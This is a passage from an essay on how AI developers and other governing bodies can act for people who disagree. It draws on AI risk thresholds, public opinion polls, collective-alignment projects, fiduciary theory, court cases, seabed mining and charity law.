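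T. M. Scanlon explained in *Preference and Urgency* (1975) why a list can still be fairer than a measure of how badly people want things. A man may be willing to go hungry to build a monument to his god, but he has a weaker claim to other people's help with the monument than he would have to their help with food. Scanlon called the claim to food more urgent. He allowed that a standard of urgency might be partly a convention, the best one available to people whose preferences differ.

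By this standard, Group 1's wish to tinker with the weights counts for less than Group 2's fear that criminals will use them to attack hospitals. But Group 3 also has an urgent interest in not living at the mercy of the one company that controls a powerful model. Open release protects people from the company but exposes them to the criminals, and restricted release does the opposite. So the company can use a list of urgent interests to identify what it should worry about, but not always to decide which worry matters most.

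### When mass death is only a risk

Any real release carries at most a chance of mass death. Suppose three groups trust the same estimate of that chance, but Group 1 would accept up to 1 in 100, Group 2 up to 1 in 1,000 and Group 3 up to 1 in 100,000. All three will reject a release with a 1 in 20 chance, and none will object, on grounds of survival, to a chance of 1 in a million. Only Group 1 will accept a chance of 1 in 500, and only Group 3 will object to 1 in 5,000.

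When people set different limits on acceptable risk, they all permit a risk within the lowest limit and all forbid one above the highest, but they disagree about anything in between. Here the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. Everyone's wish to survive doesn't settle what the company should do about a risk in that range.

The groups could reach such different limits without valuing their own lives differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what probability of extinction a benevolent planner should tolerate for the faster growth AI might bring. A much simpler calculation of the same kind shows how much the answer depends on whom the planner counts. Let V be the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy, and G the extra value if AI goes well. A risk p is worth taking if (1 − p)(V + G) > V, or equivalently if p < G/(V + G).

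If the lives of people now alive are worth 1 and AI would add a tenth to that, the planner should accept a risk of up to about 9 per cent. If she also counts future generations, worth another 99, and expects them to lose nothing from a delay, her limit falls to about 0.1 per cent. Someone who thinks it wrong to risk other people's lives for prosperity will reject both figures.

People also disagree about the size of the risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Field surveyed AI experts and found that many knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least tended to worry least. Better information might therefore close part of the gap, though people who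 are already worried may read more about the subject.

As of March 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5 per cent for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes about three of those five points to AI. That is above even Group 1's limit, but it covers the whole industry over several decades, while a board has to decide about one model. Every company's board can always argue that its own release adds very little to the total.

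Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, argue that preventing human extinction is an uncontroversial goal only until someone makes it concrete, which requires deciding what near-term sacrifices are acceptable and which aspects of human life are essential to preserve. They add that many cultures put sacred values above survival. This last point does little to weaken the ban on mass death, because a woman who would die for her faith seldom wants everyone else who holds it to die as well. It matters more when people disagree about what to give up for safety, for example whether governments should read private messages to catch someone building a weapon. Even people who agree on the sacrifices may hope that others will make them, since a country that contributes nothing to AI safety still benefits from it.

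### Settling a question without settling the reasons

People sometimes settle such disputes by agreeing on a particular outcome and leaving their deeper reasons out of it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. A Catholic, a utilitarian and a trade unionist might all agree that a company shouldn't release a model that teaches beginners to make nerve gas, without ever discussing why. Judges on the same court often work like this. But the agreement may not extend far beyond the case at hand. If the next model helps poisoners a little and vaccine researchers a lot, the three will need to discuss their reasons to decide whether the company should release it.

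In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes the "circumstances of politics", in which people need a common decision even though they disagree about what it should be. He thinks they disagree about justice and rights as deeply as they do about how to live, so they would also argue over a list like Rawls's. He proposes majority voting, by citizens or their representatives, because it gives each person's opinion equal weight. The losers then have a reason to accept the result even if they think it is wrong.

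A legislature could settle on a limit of 1 in 1,000 in this way, and Group 3 would have to live with it. Regulators already use such limits. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for people who live near a hazardous site. The British presumably don't agree on the value of life, but they have a regulator with authority to choose a number and a parliament that can overrule it.

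Humanity has neither. Somebody must also decide which options go to a vote and in what order, and when majority preferences form a cycle, that decision determines the result. Waldron's argument also does not help a company whose directors vote among themselves, because most of the people their decision affects have no vote.

### The dispute in AI ethics

Philosophers who ask which values AI systems should follow face the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since a chatbot has to answer people who disagree with one another. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that theorists should look for fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, instead of looking for the true moral principles.

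Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, think an AI system's actions should be justified to everyone they affect, using principles that a fair process has produced. They reject two popular proposals, that an AI system should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance when a system's actions affect several people, and that neither adequately addresses the need for justification. Suppose an assistant that books hospital appointments moves one patient back to make room for another. It has followed the hospital's intentions, but the patient who has to wait can reasonably ask why.

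They expect such a process to yield a complete set of principles. In the summary of a January 2025 talk at Oxford, Gabriel promised only a "fuller" set than the rival accounts provide. That weaker claim is easier to defend, because a perfectly fair vote among the three groups would not produce a complete ranking of even three options.

Leibo and colleagues dispute what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would come to share a single ethics. They argue that some disagreements persist however much education and information people get. They want developers to ask how people can live together, instead of how to align AI with human values. In their view, societies rely on courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. They think an AI system should follow the norms of its setting. A mildly offensive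 joke may be fine from an assistant that helps comedians but unacceptable from one that provides technical support. Communities would adapt their own systems, under several overlapping authorities.

Gabriel and Keeling expect people to accept a process, not to converge on values, so this criticism does not really apply to them. The two papers differ more over why people go along with a process. Leibo and colleagues observe that a society can be stable even if many of its members obey from fear, self-interest or habit. That is probably true, but stability is not enough for a company with a duty to everyone, which also has to ask whether it is treating the frightened people fairly.

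Some decisions are easier to adapt to local norms than others. A company can give a school in Lagos and a comedy club in Berlin different assistants, but it can't publish a model's weights in Berlin and withhold them in Lagos, because anyone can copy the files. Everyone has to live with the same decision about release, even if their norms differ.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want firmer limits on pluralism. They think developers should train AI to meet a non-negotiable minimum of competence within the bounds of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People's different values would affect the system's language and conventions, and a wide range of legitimate trade-offs above that minimum. This has roughly the structure of a duty based on basic common interests, but lawfulness is an odd requirement because governments can use the law to subject people to arbitrary power.

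### What people tell pollsters about AI

How much people disagree about AI is partly a matter of fact. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked respondents to choose between pairs of imaginary regulations, which differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

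Respondents chose safety over innovation by a margin of 12 percentage points, about four times the margin on either of the other questions. Respondents in all seven countries leaned towards safety, although in China the margin was too small to rule out chance. Left-wing and right-wing respondents hardly differed. People were more divided about who should be in charge. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and America preferred governments, Brazilians leaned slightly towards the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. International rules were more popular than national ones in five countries. In the other two, whose agreement an international regime would most need, the Chinese preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

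The residents of the hospital town agreed about who decides but disagreed about ends. With AI, people seem largely to agree about ends, at least one as broad as safety, and to disagree about who decides. Their agreement about safety is modest, since a margin of 12 points means that regulations putting innovation first still won roughly 44 times in 100.

Public First also asked about extinction directly when it surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States for Politico in September 2026. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that, depending on the country, between 45 and 51 per cent thought AI was already good enough and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31 to 40 per cent wanted to continue for the benefits. Between 55 and 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

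In every country, then, some people who saw such a risk did not back a pause. A few may have been undecided, but others presumably think the risk is worth running, as Group 1 does. People also disagreed about whether their country should keep up in AI. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, majorities in several countries would accept falling behind if it meant a safer approach. Yet nearly half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters thought America shouldn't give up its lead even if keeping it meant taking risks.

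Poll results depend greatly on how the question is worded. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. This is compatible with the Politico poll, because someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still want its makers to slow down. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans want their government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control. Groups 1, 2 and 3 could all be part of this apparent consensus and still disagree about which humans should have the control.

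Support for strict rules on AI at work depends heavily on who gains. A survey in 11 countries in spring 2024 found majorities everywhere for an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in Britain. But Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports that support for strict workplace rules was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. A general question about whether people favour strict regulation would not have shown this.

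For its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that runs public consultations on AI, questioned more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. It found that 55 per cent trusted AI chatbots but only about 34 per cent trusted AI companies. A developer therefore can't treat its chatbot's popularity as evidence that people accept the developer's judgement about what is good for them. The project also found that 53 per cent expected AI to make their communities better off, while 55 per cent thought it would make good jobs harder to find. *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes an eighth round, in which the project asked 1,041 people in 64 countries about the economic future they want from AI, because it believes public deliberation should shape how societies share the wealth AI creates.

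### Asking the public how AI should behave

Some developers have tried to build public opinion into their models. In 2023, for a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They kept the principles that had support across opinion groups and trained a model on them. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with the list Anthropic's staff had written.

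OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international attempt. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to questions on which reasonable people might differ. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with those rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

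The 80 per cent figure probably makes the document look more popular than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which may have affected how it interpreted the rules. All the participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI consulted them but made the decisions itself. It chose the questions, adopted some of the changes that the answers suggested and set others aside, and never asked the participants whether they approved of the final proposals.

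In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons behind the rankings by publishing the criteria that participants had rated or written for 986 questions. One question was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under some criteria, the answer should leave out religious commentary, while under another it should include relevant Islamic context. The researchers published all these conflicting criteria in one dataset. In another, they kept up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each question, and they say this version often reflects the group's dominant views.

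They also checked how well the criteria predicted the preferences of 982 people. Scores based on the criteria identified an individual's preferred answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores matched the group's average ranking about 75 per cent of the time. So a developer who looks only at averages will think people agree more than they do.

### What a majority can establish

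Results like these can show that a board is wrong about what people want. If a company announced that the whole world was impatient for more powerful models, the Politico poll would be good evidence against that claim, at least for six rich countries. Surveys can also help identify basic common interests. When people in opposed political camps and very different countries all ask for the same protection, that demand is less likely to be peculiar to the directors' own circle.

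But a majority can't create a duty just by wanting something. Most people would probably like free electricity, yet a power company doesn't wrong them by charging for it. A majority also can't waive a duty that a company owes to somebody else, such as the patients in Manila.

Philosophers have raised similar doubts about training AI on public opinion. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and written constitutions for AI. According to a summary by MINT, their research group, none of these methods gives people who reasonably disagree enough reason to think that a controversial answer is right, or that the developer had the authority to choose it. Kevin Baum and Andre Steingrüber compared giving the decision to experts with giving it to the people affected. According to CERTAIN's *New AISoLA contribution on Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment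 and Their Prospects*, they concluded that neither is enough alone, and that democratic procedures are harder to justify than people usually assume. An election has some authority because citizens, unlike people who answer a questionnaire, know that it is happening, can campaign beforehand and can vote the winners out later.

Because of the cycle, a pollster can find opposite majorities in the same public. If she asks the three groups to choose between open and restricted release, two thirds will favour open release. If she asks them to choose between open release and no release, two thirds will favour no release. Both results would be accurate, and a company could commission whichever poll it preferred.

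## Whether a general-interest duty can bind a governing body in a divided society

When people want different things, a governing body cannot satisfy all of them, so it can perform a duty to act for everyone only if the duty requires something else. Some legal theorists think the duty does, and that it binds every governing body because anyone with power over other people must use it on their behalf.

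### Acting on behalf of people who disagree

The legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent develop this theory most fully in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), where they argue that a state is a fiduciary for everyone it governs, as a trustee is for the beneficiaries of a trust. Their paper *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (2016) restates their test for legitimate power, that people must always be able to interpret what a state does as action "on behalf of every agent subject to the state's power".

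In *The Internal Morality of International Law* (2018), Fox-Decent and Criddle compare health warnings on cigarette packets with torture. The warnings limit a tobacco company's freedom of expression, but a government can defend them with reasons it could offer to anyone, including smokers and the company's shareholders. No government can plausibly tell a prisoner that it is torturing him on his behalf.

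The test rests on two older ideas. Immanuel Kant held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that nobody should have to live at the mercy of another's arbitrary will, even if the other person never abuses the power. Suppose two neighbours dispute a boundary and the stronger one moves the fence, dictating terms to an equal. A state can prevent this by giving both neighbours the same law and the same judge, but it then has far more power over them than either had over the other. On this theory, it may hold that power only if it uses it for both of them.

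Officials must therefore resist bribes and capture by private interests, treat like cases alike, and pay due regard to the legitimate interests of everyone they govern. They must also explain their decisions. For example, if a journalist complains to a human rights court that her government has restricted her freedom of speech, the court usually asks whether the government interfered with the right and, if so, whether the interference was a proportionate means to a public end. The government has to show that it was, but it doesn't have to prove that it chose the best policy, because the court accepts that several policies may be reasonable.

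A planning officer can refuse gifts from developers, apply the same rules to the mosque and the nightclub, hear objections and publish her reasons even in a town whose residents agree about almost nothing. Her duty to act in the general interest binds her because her power exists for the people subject to it, not because they share a vision of the town.

Criddle and Fox-Decent extend the theory from citizens to humanity. States have divided nearly all the habitable land on Earth among themselves. If a refugee's own state drives her out and every other state may turn her away, there is nowhere she may lawfully be, and nobody could say that the land was divided on her behalf. They conclude that states must together provide refuge. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued for a related but weaker duty. He thought a government may often put its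 own citizens first, but must at least listen to the foreigners its decisions affect and take their interests into account.

The test is better for catching abuses than for choosing between respectable policies. Open release, restricted release and no release of a powerful AI model could all pass it, as long as whoever decided had honest reasons to give the people who lost.

### Several beneficiaries and nothing to maximise

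Seth Davis, an American law professor, has been one of the theory's most persistent critics. In *The false promise of fiduciary government*, Davis (2014) objected that a private trustee serves a discrete class of people and can pursue a definite aim, such as a good return on their investments, while a public official has no such class or aim. In a later and more sympathetic article, *The Private Law State*, Davis (2018) asked whom a member of Congress is supposed to serve. It could be the people who voted for her, everyone in her district, or the whole country, and these groups often want different things.

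In *Leaders Are Not Fiduciaries*, Kelli Alces Williams (2020) applies the objection to company directors as well as politicians. Williams argues that a fiduciary needs a beneficiary with an identifiable interest, and that nobody can define a purpose for a government, or a strategy for a large company, that even half of its constituents would accept.

Private trustees often have to serve people with conflicting aims. Suppose a man leaves his savings in trust, with the income to go to his widow for life and the capital to his children after her death. The widow wants the trustee to buy bonds that pay high interest now. The children want shares that will be worth more in thirty years. They may also detest one another. The trustee still has a legal duty of impartiality, so she must consider both sides fairly and may not simply adopt the aims of the side she likes better.

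Impartiality doesn't require equal shares. In the 1990s the trustees of a British pension scheme found that it had a large surplus. They used it to reduce contributions and improve the benefits of working employees, and gave nothing extra to the pensioners. The Pensions Ombudsman thought they had been partial, but in *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman* (1999) the Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that trustees may prefer some beneficiaries to others if they use their power for its proper purpose, consider what is relevant and ignore what is not. If the trustees had favoured the employees to benefit themselves as employees, or had overlooked the pensioners, the pensioners would have had a much stronger case.

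Some scholars think public officials have long had the same duty. Lawson, Seidman and Natelson (2013) argue in *The Fiduciary Foundations of Federal Equal Protection* that eighteenth-century law required agents and public officials to treat all their beneficiaries impartially unless they had reasonable cause not to. They use this to defend *Bolling v. Sharpe*, the 1954 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down racial segregation in the schools of Washington, D.C. Bray and Miller (2020) dispute this history in *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism*, arguing that in 1789 there was no general "fiduciary law", only separate rules for relationships such as trusts and agency. Even so, the principle doesn't depend on its age, though Lawson and colleagues admit that the old rules were too imprecise to decide every case.

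The duty of impartiality answers much of Davis's objection, because a trustee can have binding duties to people who want incompatible things without having a single quantity to maximise. Davis accepts in his later article that when beneficiaries are divided, loyalty becomes "an obligation of due regard". He adds that borrowing from private law involves a trade-off, since detailed rules, such as those for investing a widow's savings, fit public bodies badly, while general ideas fit them better but give less guidance. Due regard is a general idea, so it can bind a city council, but the council can seldom use it to decide where to build a hospital.

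Pension trustees have a list of members, but somebody has to decide who counts as a beneficiary of a public body. Miller and Gold avoid the need for a list by letting a fiduciary serve an abstract purpose, though somebody then has to choose the purpose. Davis points out that a state can be a fiduciary and still be loyal only to its own citizens. Criddle and Fox-Decent extend the duty to humanity only by adding the moral premise that states may not unilaterally set policies whose side effects prejudice the rights of foreigners. The premise is plausible, for much the same reason that an engineer who runs a dam has to think about the villagers downstream. But it needs a moral defence, since trust law doesn't supply it.

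In *The Public Trust* (2018), the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott accepts that officials have a duty to the public but denies that it is generally a fiduciary one. He gives the example of a public museum. Its staff must put aside their private interests, as trustees do, but the museum has no private interest to put aside, because its interest is the public's. On his view, public bodies serve the good of a community rather than the interests of a class of beneficiaries. For a town or a country, the distinction may make little difference, since a corrupt planning officer breaches her duty on either account. It matters more for humanity, which has hardly any common life for a public body to serve.

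Williams (2024), in *The Harm in the Fiduciary Myth*, wants to drop the fiduciary language altogether. She thinks leaders are more like salespeople, who offer voters or investors a strategy and their own trustworthiness, and that people who mistake them for trustees misjudge how little control they have. She adds that the threat of litigation sets leaders and the public against each other when the law should be encouraging empathy. Her warning about mistaking leaders for trustees is fair, because someone who believes that a board must legally put him first may watch it less carefully than he should. But a salesperson only has to satisfy customers, and many people who suffer from a leader's decisions are neither voters nor investors, such as the residents of a fishing village across the border from a new dam.

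### Public reasons and private motives

Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob raise a different objection, that the theory works well for judges but not for international law. In *Fiduciary Political Theory* (2016), they argue that a fiduciary must think properly as well as act properly. She must deliberate about her beneficiary's interests, do so for the right reasons, and look out for new information about those interests. International law, in their view, deals with how states behave, not how they think.

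Leib and Galoob imagine a government that refuses to extradite people to a country, not knowing that the country tortures prisoners. Its only aim is to please a third country. They say the government complies with human rights law by accident, whereas a fiduciary can't fulfil her duties by accident.

Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that this asks more of fiduciaries than the law does. A trustee who makes an unauthorised profit has to hand it over even if she acted in good faith. Conversely, a trustee who looks after a beneficiary well because they share a religion, or because she hopes to go to heaven, has not breached any duty. They also say the example misdescribes the law, because a government with no reason to suspect torture had no duty to refuse extradition.

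They add that international law does examine how governments reach some decisions. In *Agiza v. Sweden*, the United Nations Committee Against Torture held that a state can breach the Convention against Torture by deporting someone in reckless disregard of a serious risk of torture, even if the torture never happens. In *Suresh v. Canada*, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a man's claim for relief from deportation because the government had not disclosed enough of its case in time for him to answer it.

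This reply seems right about the law, and it matters a good deal for divided governing bodies. Councillors who vote for the same clinic may have very different motives, and one may only want to keep his seat. If the duty required all of them to have the right motives, the council would hardly ever fulfil it. Councillors can much more easily agree to publish their reasons and let others test them.

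A council can hide a bad motive behind a respectable reason. If it says it closed a school to save money, an auditor can check whether the closure saved any, and whether the council kept open a more expensive school in a richer district. This check works only if the auditor has access to the records and the council can't dismiss her.

### Who decides what the people want

In *Public and Private Fiduciaries* (2024), the legal scholar Kate Jackson worries that those who check the governing body will end up governing. She starts from the difference between a private client and the public. If an estate agent sells a house for less than the owner told him to accept, a court can compare the sale with her instructions. The public gives no such instructions, so a judge who enforces a duty of loyalty to the people has to decide what the people want.

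In one of Jackson's examples, voters elect a prosecutor who has promised to concentrate on white-collar crime, because her predecessors concentrated on property crimes by members of minorities. The prosecutor believes this makes enforcement more impartial, but a judge could decide that it breaches her duty of impartiality. In another, a court strikes down a climate law because legislators didn't pay enough attention to research by fossil fuel companies. Jackson thinks demagogues benefit too, because if everyone talks as though the people had a single set of interests, a politician can claim to be the only person who understands them.

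American courts have applied a broad version of the duty. According to Davis, federal prosecutors in the 1970s began to use a law against depriving citizens of "honest services" to pursue officials who hadn't harmed anyone's property. One appeal court held that the Governor of Maryland could be liable for promoting legislation that helped his friends in the racetrack business, although prosecutors hadn't shown he had a direct interest in it. The Supreme Court eventually confined the law to bribes and kickbacks, because a wider reading risked being too vague for a criminal statute.

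Bray and Miller are suspicious of how flexible arguments from fiduciary duty are. When Barack Obama was President, some scholars argued that the Constitution's supposed fiduciary duties were a reason to strike down his health insurance law. Under Donald Trump, others argued that these duties included a ban on self-dealing. Bray and Miller think the old language of public trust offers moral guidance, not duties that courts can enforce.

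None of these critics thinks officials may steal. The dispute is about how much further judges should go. Whatever the answer, officials surely have duties that judges don't enforce. No higher court reviews the decisions of the United States Supreme Court, but its justices would still do wrong if they decided cases by tossing a coin.

Jackson's remedy is elections. She thinks company law is a better model for public office than the law of trusts, because a company's shareholders are numerous and often disagree. Courts generally leave business decisions to the directors while protecting the shareholders' right to vote and to obtain information. This works for people who have a vote, but not for foreigners or future generations, and no electorate could remove a body that claims to act for humanity. Such a body would define humanity's interests for itself, which is what Jackson fears from judges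 and demagogues.

### A fares cut in London

In May 1981 the Labour Party won control of the Greater London Council after promising to cut bus and Underground fares by a quarter. The new council made the cut and paid for it with an extra charge on the rates, a local property tax, which the London boroughs had to collect. Bromley, a Conservative borough without an Underground station, went to court. In December the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held unanimously in *Bromley v Greater London Council* that the policy was unlawful.

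The judges relied partly on a statute that required the council to promote "integrated, efficient and economic" transport, and partly on a fiduciary duty that earlier courts had said councils owed their ratepayers. Lord Diplock thought the council had to weigh this duty against its duty to passengers. He objected especially that the extra spending would cost London about £50 million in central government grants, which ratepayers would have to make up without any improvement in the service. The judges also criticised councillors for acting as though the manifesto had left them no choice.

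The case supports much of what Jackson says. Londoners disagreed about whether public transport should pay its way. They had just voted in an election where this was an issue, and five unelected judges overruled the winners. A duty to ratepayers is also an odd way to be impartial, since it singles out one of the groups the council had to serve. But businesses paid a large share of the rates and had no vote, so the election gave them little protection. The lost grant was also a real cost, whatever one thinks of cheap fares.

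The council had to roughly double fares in March 1982. It then drew up a plan to cut them again by about a quarter, this time with a detailed study of the effects on passengers and ratepayers. The High Court upheld that plan in January 1983. A duty to weigh everyone's interests could therefore bind an elected council and still leave it free to choose cheap fares. The 1981 judges' reasoning was weaker where they went beyond this duty and relied on their own view of how a transport system should pay for itself.

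### Mining on behalf of mankind

Parliament could have changed the law on London's fares at any time, but the International Seabed Authority, which acts for mankind under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, has no legislature above it. The Authority controls mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its members, 169 states and the European Union, disagree about whether anyone should mine there.

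Parts of the deep Pacific floor are covered with potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt and manganese. Some governments want the metals or the revenue, while others fear permanent damage to species that biologists have barely begun to describe. By the end of 2025, about forty governments had called for a ban, a moratorium or a pause. The Convention supports both sides, since it provides both for mining that benefits mankind, with special attention to developing countries, and for effective protection of the marine environment.

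The duty still bars any state from claiming part of this seabed as its territory, and it requires the Authority to share the financial benefits of mining equitably. In 2011 a special chamber of the law of the sea tribunal advised that states sponsoring mining companies must take active steps to make those companies comply with the rules. It held that poorer states generally have the same responsibilities as rich ones, because otherwise companies would seek out the sponsor with the weakest standards.

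The Authority also deals with conflicts of interest through its membership rules. Its 36-member Council reserves seats for large consumers of the metals, investors in seabed mining, countries that export the same metals from mines on land, and developing countries with special interests. This is a sensible way to give each group a hearing. The voting rules are less even-handed, because opponents of a mining application need far more votes than supporters if the Authority's expert commission recommends it. The Council must then approve the application unless two thirds of those voting, including a majority in each of its chambers, reject it.

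In 2021 the island state of Nauru, which sponsored a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, used a treaty clause that gave the Council two years to finish its mining regulations. The deadline passed in July 2023, and the Council ended its July 2025 meetings without adopting the regulations. The delay favoured opponents of mining, because it gave them most of what they wanted for the time being.

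In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under a 1980 US law. The United States has never joined the Convention. The Metals Company applied for a US permit within days, and in January 2026 US regulators adopted a rule that let companies apply to explore and mine in a single step. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, objected that no state may exploit these minerals outside the Convention. The Council asked its experts to investigate whether companies with exploration contracts were complying with them.

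Disagreement about mining has slowed the Authority, but its members have kept negotiating under the Convention and have mostly accepted that the Authority should decide. The American permits are a greater threat because they challenge the Authority's right to decide. A governing body can apparently survive disagreement about what benefits mankind more easily than a powerful country's refusal to accept that right.

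### Trustees whom nobody appointed

After the First World War, the victors governed Germany's former colonies and much of the former Ottoman Empire as mandates under the League of Nations. The League's Covenant called the well-being and development of the inhabitants "a sacred trust of civilisation". Nauru's trustees, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, mined the island's phosphate, sold it cheaply to their own farmers and paid the islanders a small royalty. Nauru became independent in 1968 and later sued Australia over the land that mining had ruined. Australia settled in 1993 for 107 million Australian dollars.

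A defender of the fiduciary theory can say that these were simply bad trustees, since selling your ward's property to yourself at a discount is a clear breach of trust. But the defender would find it harder to explain what would have been wrong with an honest mandate, in which competent officials charged a fair price for the phosphate and spent the money on the islanders' schools.

Nobody had asked the Nauruans who should govern them. The Covenant did require the wishes of some former Ottoman communities to be a principal consideration in choosing who governed them. An American commission visited Syria in 1919 and found strong opposition to French rule, but France received the mandate the following year. People in the mandates could petition the League about their government, but only through that government, and the League didn't consider petitions that challenged the mandate itself.

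Davis sees this as part of a longer history in which colonial governments used the language of trusteeship to deny Indigenous peoples their land and their right to govern themselves. He notes that Indigenous peoples often want to make their own laws, rather than only have a state act in their interests. The language of trusteeship hasn't always brought them a trustee's protection either. When the Jicarilla Apache Nation sued the American government for mismanaging its trust funds, the Supreme Court excused the government from a disclosure rule that applies to ordinary trustees, on the grounds that it also had other public responsibilities. Fox-Decent and Criddle accept part of Davis's criticism, agreeing that acting on people's behalf may not be enough to make a state legitimate if it gained its power through aggression or colonial annexation.

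Philip Pettit's *Just Freedom* (2014) helps to explain why. Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, dotes on his wife Nora and lets her do almost anything she likes, but the law of the time allows him to stop her whenever he chooses. Pettit thinks Nora is unfree even while Torvald indulges her, because everything she does depends on his continuing goodwill. An honest mandate would have put the Nauruans in the same position. Criddle and Fox-Decent have good reason to accept this conclusion, since their theory rests partly on freedom from arbitrary power.

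Supporters of the theory usually see its independence from consent as an advantage, because hardly anyone has consented to the state they live in. Criddle and Fox-Decent's favourite comparison is with parents, whom children don't choose. But children need someone to decide for them, and adults mostly don't. In their theory, international law entrusts states with power over their people by recognising them as states. Nobody has entrusted such power to an organisation that only announces that it will act for humanity.

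An organisation may still have duties to people who share no common purpose. A kidnapper ought to feed the child he has taken, but feeding her doesn't make him her guardian. Similarly, an organisation that acquires great power over people has to use it fairly and explain its decisions to them, whether or not anyone gave it that power. Performing these duties well doesn't give it the right to decide what is good for them.

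Pettit holds that people are free under a government if they share equally in controlling it and can effectively contest its decisions. They can do this without sharing a goal. Voters who want opposite things can remove the same minister, and a landowner and her tenant can appeal to the same court. Humanity as a whole lacks such institutions for most purposes, and agreement about how to live wouldn't by itself create them. An organisation that takes its duty to humanity seriously therefore has a reason to help build outside bodies that can overrule it, even if it is confident that it would decide better alone.

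## How charity law and company law tie private boards to a public purpose

Courts already overrule some private boards that hold money or power for the public. English judges have supervised charities for more than four hundred years, and since 2013 Delaware's judges have had a much smaller role in supervising public benefit corporations. Neither arrangement requires people to agree on goals. Someone still has to decide what a public purpose means, and charity law leaves more of that decision to judges than company law does.

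### Why a charity can do without beneficiaries

Early in the nineteenth century, Ann Cracherode left the rest of her estate to the Bishop of Durham, to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. Her relatives challenged the gift in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* and won the money, even though the Bishop didn't want it for himself. Sir William Grant, who first heard the case in 1804, reasoned that a trust needs somebody in whose favour a court can order the trustee to act. Nobody could complain to a court if the Bishop spent this money badly, and Grant thought that "an uncontrollable power of disposition would be ownership, and not trust".

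If Cracherode had written "charity" instead of "benevolence", the gift would have been valid. A charitable trust needs no beneficiary, because the Attorney General can take its trustees to court on the public's behalf and judges have a long line of cases on what counts as charitable, which they lack for benevolence. Charities are the main private example of what Miller and Gold call a governance mandate, and *Morice* explains why the law doesn't let people create such mandates for any purpose.

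The distinction can cost charities money. Caleb Diplock left his fortune to "charitable or benevolent" purposes, and after he died in 1936 his executors gave more than £200,000 of it to 139 charities. In *Chichester Diocesan Fund v Simpson* (1944), the House of Lords held that the whole gift failed because the word "or" let the executors choose benevolent purposes that were not charitable. Diplock's relatives tried to recover the money from the charities.

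A trust simply for "the benefit of humanity" might fail for the same reason, but in 1931 the Court of Appeal upheld a gift to "my country England" by treating it as limited to charitable purposes.

### How judges test for public benefit

Judges worked out what is charitable from a list of good causes in the preamble to a statute of 1601. In 1891 Lord Macnaghten sorted these causes into four groups: relieving poverty, advancing education, advancing religion, and other purposes beneficial to the community. The last group has never included everything useful. In *National Anti-Vivisection Society v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1947), a House of Lords case, Lord Wright remarked that healthy sports benefit the public but are not generally charitable, whereas scientific research usually is. Parliament later made amateur sport a charitable purpose.

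A charity must also benefit the public rather than a private group. In *Oppenheim v Tobacco Securities Trust* (1951), a trust to educate the children of employees of British American Tobacco failed because the children qualified only through their parents' employer, even though the company and its subsidiaries employed more than 110,000 people. The test depends more on how people qualify than on how many do, so a school for one small village would have passed.

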